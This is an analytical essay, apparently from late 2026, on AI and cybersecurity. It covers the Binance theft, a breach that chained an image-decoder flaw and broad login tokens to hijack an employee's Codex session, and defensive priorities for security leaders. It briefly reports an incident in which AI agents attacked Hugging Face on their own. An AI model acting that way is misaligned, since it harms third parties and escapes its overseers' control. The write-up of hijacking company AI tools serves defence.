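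The consultancy also counts the Hugging Face incident, in which the model found new vulnerabilities on its own. That incident is stronger evidence of what a model can do outside a simulation, but no criminal or government was directing the model.

### The Binance theft

The largest theft of the year, in which hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, seems to have depended very little on AI. The FBI blames North Korea (Constantin, 2026, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*).

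The operation began in June, and Binance published its first account of it on 3 November. The hackers got into two software engineers' computers through a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement, and later drained the money through a third engineer's computer. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the exchange has since rebuilt systems and canceled credentials connected with the affected engineers.

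Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, described the steps of the attack in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. They included a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused login details and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," Segal said. The exception was on 20 October, when the attackers used one of Binance's own AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers. Cybore sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has an interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, but his list of steps is consistent with Binance's account.

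Attackers can use AI even for steps that don't require it. Constantin writes that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research their targets and make their deceptions more convincing. For example, whoever wrote the recruiter's messages might have used a model, and no one would be able to tell afterwards.

The Binance attack was a chain in the everyday sense, since each step gave the attackers what they needed for the next, and the overly broad permission resembles OpenAI's overly broad tokens. People were evidently able to put this chain together by hand. Under the cost model, ten experts working full time from June to October at $150 an hour would cost about $1.2 million. With $6.3 billion to gain, the attempt would be worthwhile even with a one in 5,000 chance of success. Complexity could not have protected Binance from a patient, government-backed group, and cheaper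 searches change little for a target that valuable. Cheaper searches matter most for smaller companies, and thefts from them are much less likely to make the news.

The attackers used Binance's AI tool much as Hacktron used an employee's Codex session to open its pull request in the OpenAI breach. In both cases, the intruders took over an AI tool that the company had already connected to its own systems, so they could use the tool's access without finding another flaw.

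## What security leaders can change

In the cost model, a company can deter attackers by making the search more expensive or the prize smaller. But if the price of computing halves, that cancels out either a doubling of the search cost or a halving of the prize, although a smaller prize still limits the damage when somebody gets in. Only a hard barrier keeps its value as the search gets cheaper. Most of the measures below raise the cost or shrink the prize, and a few can create a hard barrier.

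| Measure | Step of the Hacktron route it affects | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow token scopes | Forum login to ChatGPT and Codex | Finding out what relies on broad tokens | One service doesn't check |
| Short token lifetimes | The same step | More frequent renewals | The intruder waits for new logins |
| Separate staff accounts | Forum login to employees' accounts | A second account for some staff | Customers stay exposed |
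| Tracking components and fixes | Picture to forum server | Reviewing many small changes | No corrected package exists yet |
| Limits on AI assistants | Employee's account to the monorepo | Slower work for programmers | One huge repository is hard to divide |
| Removing unused systems | Probably none | Finding out who still uses them | The forum was in use |
| Detection and revocation | Every step on a live system | False alarms | A quiet attacker |
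| Testing with AI | Possibly both flaws | Checking the reports | Suppliers' systems may be off limits |

### Token scopes and lifetimes

OpenAI narrowed the forum's tokens in less than a day, so the change itself can be quick. A company making this change before a breach spends most of its effort finding out what relies on the broad tokens. Each service can record the tokens it would have refused while still accepting them. After a few weeks, the company can see from the record which programs need a narrower token of their own. Once those programs have them, the services can start refusing the broad tokens.

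The barrier holds only if every service checks the tokens it receives. If a company has 30 services and each has a 99 percent chance of checking correctly, there is about a 26 percent chance that at least one doesn't. An automatic test could present a forum token to every service each night and raise an alarm if any accepts it. Brockman says OpenAI does something similar by continuously testing what he calls security invariants, the security properties its staff believe to be true.

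When tokens expire quickly, fewer stolen ones still work. Suppose 60 employees each sign in to a forum once a month, at random times. If tokens last 30 days, an intruder who takes over the server finds about 60 working ones. If they last an hour, the intruder usually finds none and waits about 12 hours on average for the next employee to sign in. Hacktron's researchers entered the employee's account at least seven and a half hours after they took control of the forum, so such a wait would have delayed them but not stopped them.

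Services usually renew short-lived tokens with a second, longer-lived token so that users don't have to type a password every hour. If the forum's server stores both tokens, the intruder can steal the longer-lived one, and the other's short lifetime gives very little protection.

### Keeping outside services away from staff accounts

Trent argues that a break-in at a community site should never put production accounts at risk, and recommends separate identities for the two. An employee who answers questions on the forum would have an account that works only on the forum. The researchers could still have taken over the forum, but they would not have found a login there that they could have used to reach an employee's Codex.

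Separate staff accounts help protect the company, but they wouldn't have protected most of the people at risk. rootxharsh and colleagues write that anyone who logged in to the forum could have lost control of their ChatGPT and Codex accounts, and most of those people didn't work for OpenAI. Narrow scopes would have protected both staff and customers.

The drawback is that a few dozen people need a second account, and some will find it annoying and use their main account instead. The login service can prevent that by refusing to sign staff accounts in to services that other companies run. This single rule is easier to maintain than a policy that every employee has to remember.

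Separation matters most where a supplier runs the service. Discourse hosted the forum, so OpenAI could not have updated libheif on the server even if it had known about the flaw. It could have asked Discourse to hurry or to reject HEIF images, but otherwise it had to trust the supplier. A CISO with hundreds of suppliers is better off assuming that one of them will be breached this year and checking what an intruder could reach with that supplier's logins.

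### Fixes nobody labeled as security fixes

A company can't fix a component it doesn't know it runs. A software bill of materials lists everything in a product, including the parts that come with the operating system. Discourse's own dependency files left out libheif, so only a list made from the finished server image would have included it. Tools can produce such a list automatically, but deciding what to do with several hundred entries is harder.

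Trent recommends treating every program that decodes uploaded files as something an attacker can exploit, and copying in security fixes even when the original developers didn't label them as security fixes. Trent also says that no one in the chain from Debian to OpenAI treated the decoder as a boundary they had to defend. That seems right, and it is probably normal, since each could reasonably think another was responsible.

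Until recently, only the largest companies could practically search for unlabeled security fixes. AI lowers the cost of reading changes more than the cost of checking the ones it flags. Suppose a company uses 500 components that each receive 200 changes a year. At five cents per change, having a model read all 100,000 would cost $5,000. If it flagged 1 percent as possible security fixes, and an engineer at $150 an hour needed half an hour to check each one, the checking would cost $75,000. Every company that uses the same components would be paying for the same work, so it makes more sense for a distributor such as Debian to do it once, perhaps with money from the companies that benefit.

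Trent also advises companies to pin versions, which means specifying the exact version of each component to use. Pinning protects against a harmful or broken update, but it also keeps old flaws in place until somebody changes the pinned version. A company that pins its components and then neglects them will end up with the problem the forum had.

The easiest protection is to accept fewer file types. If the forum had refused HEIF pictures, the researchers would have had to find another way in, though some iPhone owners would have had to convert their pictures before uploading them. Few companies review which formats they accept, because each was presumably useful to somebody when a developer added it.

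### AI assistants with access to code

The employee's Codex session could read private code and propose changes to it. A programmer usually needs an assistant to do both, but only for one project. A company can limit the assistant's access to that project, make it read-only unless the programmer asks for more, and have it expire after a few weeks without use.

OpenAI's monorepo would have made it hard to limit what an assistant can read. GitHub grants access by repository, so an assistant that can read part of a repository can normally read all of it. Splitting a repository that has had more than a million pull requests and issues would take a long time and make it harder for programmers to change several parts of the product together. A company with many small repositories can limit its assistants' access in an afternoon.

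Read-only access would have prevented the pull request but not theft of the code. A physical security key that the employee has to touch before each pull request would have had the same effect, since the researchers had a stolen session but not the key. However, companies connect assistants to their code so that the assistants can work unattended, and a programmer who has to approve 50 requests a day will soon approve them without looking.

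The advice to use AI for defense makes this problem worse. Brockman tells companies to give their security team an agent with approved access to code, infrastructure settings and technical documentation. An intruder who took over that agent could learn in detail how the company's systems work. Hacktron and the Binance thieves both used AI tools that the targets themselves had connected. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a partial answer. OpenAI's agents work in isolated copies of the systems, each of which exists for one run and is then deleted with its contents, and a central service holds the passwords and rules. That limits what an intruder can take from any one run, but it makes the central service a very attractive target.

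### Removing what nobody uses

After the Hugging Face incident, Brockman asked ChatGPT to assess his personal website, a simple site with no logins. In about 15 minutes it found 13 issues, many of them probably harmless on their own. Over the next hour it fixed them, partly by removing an insecure version of jQuery, a library of ready-made code for web pages, and moving the site off one of its two hosting companies.

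Brockman could allow this because he owned the site and nobody else's work depended on it. In a company, the hard part is finding out who depends on a system. Administrators sometimes switch one off for a day and wait for complaints, which works well for systems people use daily but badly for a program that produces the tax report every January.

Removing a system also removes the flaws nobody has found yet, which patching can't do. Removal probably wouldn't have stopped Hacktron, though, because OpenAI's customers were using the forum and the employee may well have been using the connection between Codex and GitHub. Nobody seems to have needed the forum login's ability to open ChatGPT, but an inventory of systems wouldn't have listed it. An inventory has to cover permissions too, including those that exist only because nobody restricted them.

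### Noticing an intruder and canceling credentials

Trent complains that almost nobody noticed the repeated crashes in Hacktron's wider campaign. Those crashes could have set off an alarm, which would be easy to build because most companies already record crashes for their engineers. It might have caught less on OpenAI's forum, because the researchers had made most of their failed attempts on their own copies of the software.

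Narrow scopes also make attacks easier to detect. Once a service refuses forum tokens, hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to present one, so each refusal is worth investigating. Alerts on ordinary behavior, such as an employee opening a pull request from an unfamiliar place, go off far more often and are usually false alarms caused by travel.

OpenAI took 14 hours from report to fix, which was good work, as Trent acknowledges. But those hours are counted from when the researchers contacted OpenAI, and an attacker wouldn't have reported the breach. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through AISI's hardened test network took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A company that takes 14 hours to respond to an alarm could lose a similar network before it finishes responding, even if the attacker's first step triggers the alarm.

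The Hugging Face incident shows how much time a company saves by canceling credentials early. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had detected an attack by AI agents. OpenAI started revoking affected credentials on 19 July, after tracing an intrusion in its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in the investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them without knowing who the intruder was. OpenAI realized only then that both companies were looking at the same incident.

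A company that cancels credentials on suspicion will sometimes be wrong, and its staff will then lose part of a morning logging in again. Cancellation also may not take effect immediately, because many services accept a token until it expires rather than checking with the login service every time, which would be slow. On those services, a canceled token can keep working for up to its full lifetime, which is probably a better reason for short lifetimes than the one given above.

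Brockman writes that AI now sorts almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a person sees them, while people still make the most consequential decisions. He advises other companies to start by having an agent review old alerts with known outcomes, without the power to change anything. This is sensible because a company can learn how often the agent is wrong before relying on it.

### OpenAI's search of its own systems

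Brockman reported that about a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers moved to defensive work for a time. He was probably referring to what the company calls its "code red". OpenAI says this effort involved more than 250 people, covered more than 100 service areas and took precedence over everything except critical business operations.

The Hacktron breach may not have been the main cause. Brockman traces the urgency to the Hugging Face incident, which he says showed that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in real attacks. His post mentions a model due at the end of August, so he wrote it before Hacktron went public, which may be why he doesn't mention the breach. OpenAI attributes its faster security work to the abilities of its new models, and lists further reading on Hugging Face but not on Hacktron. 吕 describes the move as part of a review after the breach. The dates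 fit that account, but they don't show that the breach led to the move.

Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff raised security concerns internally even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Brockman advises giving an agent the backlog of old security tickets and bounty reports to pick out the ones that matter. A CISO could do this before paying for any new search, since existing warnings are the cheapest source of leads a company has.

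OpenAI's teams closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day of the effort, before they had finished listing the company's systems. The figures that followed say more about where the work lies:

| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Findings that duplicated another finding | 37% |
| Findings that agents reproduced on a running system | 19.5% |
| False alarms remaining after that test | 0.81% |
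| Assignments that the receiving team accepted | 90.6% |
| Fixes that engineers later had to undo | 0.53% |

If all these shares refer to the same pool, 1,000 reports would contain 370 duplicates, and agents would reproduce only 195 on a running system. An engineer who read only those 195, instead of all 1,000, would find one or two false alarms. Since checking reports was the expensive part of AISI's exercise too, this filter is probably worth more to a company than a model that finds slightly more flaws.

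The 0.81 percent figure doesn't measure how many real flaws the filter missed. Some findings failed to reproduce because the test copy lacked a component or had the wrong settings, and OpenAI says it had to learn to tell these apart from false findings. Building copies realistic enough for testing became the bottleneck. A company with old or unusual systems will find this harder than OpenAI did, and may have no copy to test on.

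Codex wrote all the fixes, and engineers rarely had to undo one. But follow-up checks showed that some fixes had been accepted into the code without reaching every machine that needed them. A manager who counted accepted fixes would have thought the company safer than it was. OpenAI responded by retesting the running systems, and it still has people review important changes.

All of this comes from OpenAI, which sells the tools. Its page ends by inviting readers to apply for its cybersecurity models or call their account team. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI is hosting 300 security leaders at its HQ on Thursday*, expected Brockman to announce wider access to those tools at the event, and The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* describes the field as a direction he wants for the company. But Brockman says competitors' products would work as well. The figures are believable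 because some are unflattering, but OpenAI chose which ones to publish and hasn't said what the effort cost.

On 2 November OpenAI announced another such effort with an outside firm, Cathedral. Outsiders notice things that employees have stopped seeing. However, Cathedral's researchers will be using OpenAI's models, so if those models miss some kinds of flaw, the new search may miss them too. Antirez's point that repeated searches with the same model eventually find little would be a reason to also try a competitor's model, such as Claude, which Hacktron used to get in.

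The larger bug bounties that Hale reported should help too. In the cost model, a researcher needs a 48 percent chance of success to break even with a $6,500 reward, and doubling the reward would cut that to 24 percent. Higher rewards therefore attract more honest researchers, but only to systems the bounty program covers, and in July the program excluded the forum.

### Simplify or patch faster

Practitioners who accept that AI helps attackers still disagree about what to do first. Schneier has wanted simpler systems since the 1990s, and Check Point's Dor wants companies to consolidate their security tools. Brockman puts more weight on speed, with agents that find and fix flaws within hours. Trent mostly wants companies to do the dull work they already know about and to stop mistaking fast product releases for a security program.

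Faster patching would have reduced exposure to the libheif flaw only modestly. Debian corrected its package 81 days after the flaw entered the public catalog, so a company that took another two weeks to install the correction was exposed for 95 days. Installing it the same day would have shortened that exposure by about 15 percent, and most companies would need a lot of work to patch that quickly. Speed matters much more after a fix is out, as in Epoch AI's Firefox example.

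A company that writes its own software doesn't have to wait for a supplier, which may be why OpenAI is optimistic about speed. Brockman also expects models to write far more secure code and to prove mathematically that programs are safe. Such proofs could rule out memory errors like the one in libheif. They would help less with the login flaw, because a proof only shows that a program follows its specification, and a login service's specification can itself be flawed.

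When people recommend simpler systems, they sometimes mean fewer parts and sometimes fewer ways to get from one part to another. Consolidation, such as replacing 20 separate logins with one shared login or 12 security products with one platform, usually reduces the number of parts but can add ways to get between them. Hacktron used the shared login to get from a message board to the source code. Connections matter more than the number of parts to an attacker who chains flaws, so a company with 20 separate systems that can't reach each other may be better off than one with five that can.

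It seems to me a mistake to treat these as rival programs, but a CISO with a fixed budget does have to choose.

Whether to focus on fixing flaws or restricting access depends mostly on who controls the software. A company that writes and runs its own software can fix flaws quickly, while one that buys nearly everything gets more from restricting what each product can reach.

### A telecom operator in 14 countries

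Nair's employer, Airtel Africa, runs mobile networks in 14 countries and buys nearly everything it uses. Like any operator of that kind, it has equipment of different ages from many suppliers. Its engineers usually can't fix flaws in this equipment themselves. When a supplier sends an update, they have to test it and install it at night, site by site, because people depend on the network for emergency calls and, in much of Africa, for payments. Replacing the oldest equipment takes years and needs money that a CISO doesn't control.

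Separating the national networks is faster than simplifying them. Suppose each of the 14 networks has 40 minor flaws. If the networks are all connected, an attacker has 560 flaws to combine, which makes 313,040 ordered pairs. If nothing can pass between the networks, there are 14 × 1,560 = 21,840 pairs, or 93 percent fewer, even though the operator hasn't fixed any flaws. In practice the countries will share a login system, a billing system and some head-office staff, and each of these reconnects the networks, so the operator would have to guard them much more carefully than the rest.

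Security leaders can also limit suppliers' remote access. If 20 suppliers each have a standing connection to all 14 national networks, the operator has 280 such connections. A supplier who needs ten hours a month for maintenance could have a connection that opens only for those hours, or about 1.4 percent of the time. Someone who stole the supplier's password would usually find the connection closed. This wouldn't stop a patient intruder, who could wait for the next maintenance night, but the operator's staff would know when to watch.

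Airtel Africa also runs a cybersecurity awareness program and encourages customers to protect their personal information. Such training might have helped at Binance, where the thieves used fake job interviews, but it wouldn't have helped at OpenAI, because the employees whose accounts the researchers entered had only signed in to their own company's forum.

Airtel Africa's Indian parent company, Bharti Airtel, sells a managed service to counter cyber threats. *Airtel launches Secure Workforce to tackle AI-era cyber threats* (Cygnus, 2026) describes it as a combination of secure remote access, protection for staff devices, monitoring of AI applications and "zero trust", an approach in which every request must be authenticated, even if it comes from inside the network. Zero trust is a reasonable principle for an operator with so much old equipment. But a stolen token identifies the attacker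 as its rightful owner, so a zero-trust system that didn't also check the token's scope or the user's device would have let Hacktron's researchers through.

### An order of priority for a small team

A company with one or two security people can't run a code red. OpenAI has called for tools, funding and hands-on help for organizations with limited budgets, especially those that run critical infrastructure, but a small team can't count on getting that help. The list below starts with whatever removes the most risk per hour of staff time. The hour estimates are guesses for a company of about 100 people that buys most of its software.

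1. Turn on automatic updates wherever possible (a day). If an attacker can build an exploit from a published fix for $1,000 and has a 10 percent chance of success with it, any prize above $10,000 makes the attempt worthwhile. Almost every company has something worth that much. An automatic update will occasionally break something, which for a small company is usually the lesser problem.

2. Restrict what each login opens, starting with services that other companies run (a week). This is the likeliest place to get a hard barrier. Small companies can't change how a supplier issues tokens, but they can keep administrators' accounts off outside services and refuse permissions that a service doesn't need.

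3. Go through the AI assistants and other applications connected to email, files and code, and disconnect those that nobody has used lately (a day, then an hour a month). This shrinks the prize and removes routes at the same time. Assistants that only need to read should lose permission to write.

4. Practice canceling every login and token at once (half a day, twice a year). The team should know how long it takes and which services ignore the cancellation. A decoy password takes a few minutes to add and rarely gives false alarms.

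5. Have an AI agent examine the login settings and whatever faces the internet (two days at first). Brockman puts this earlier, and the computing is cheap enough to justify that. Checking the results isn't. If the agent reports 100 problems and each takes two hours to check, one person has five weeks of work, so a small team should search a small area and fix what it finds before it searches the next.

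6. Replace or retire old systems as contracts end. This does more in the long run than several of the measures above, but it takes years, and an attacker can search the company this week.

A company that sells software it wrote should move the AI search up to second place, because nobody else will fix the software's flaws and they also expose its customers.
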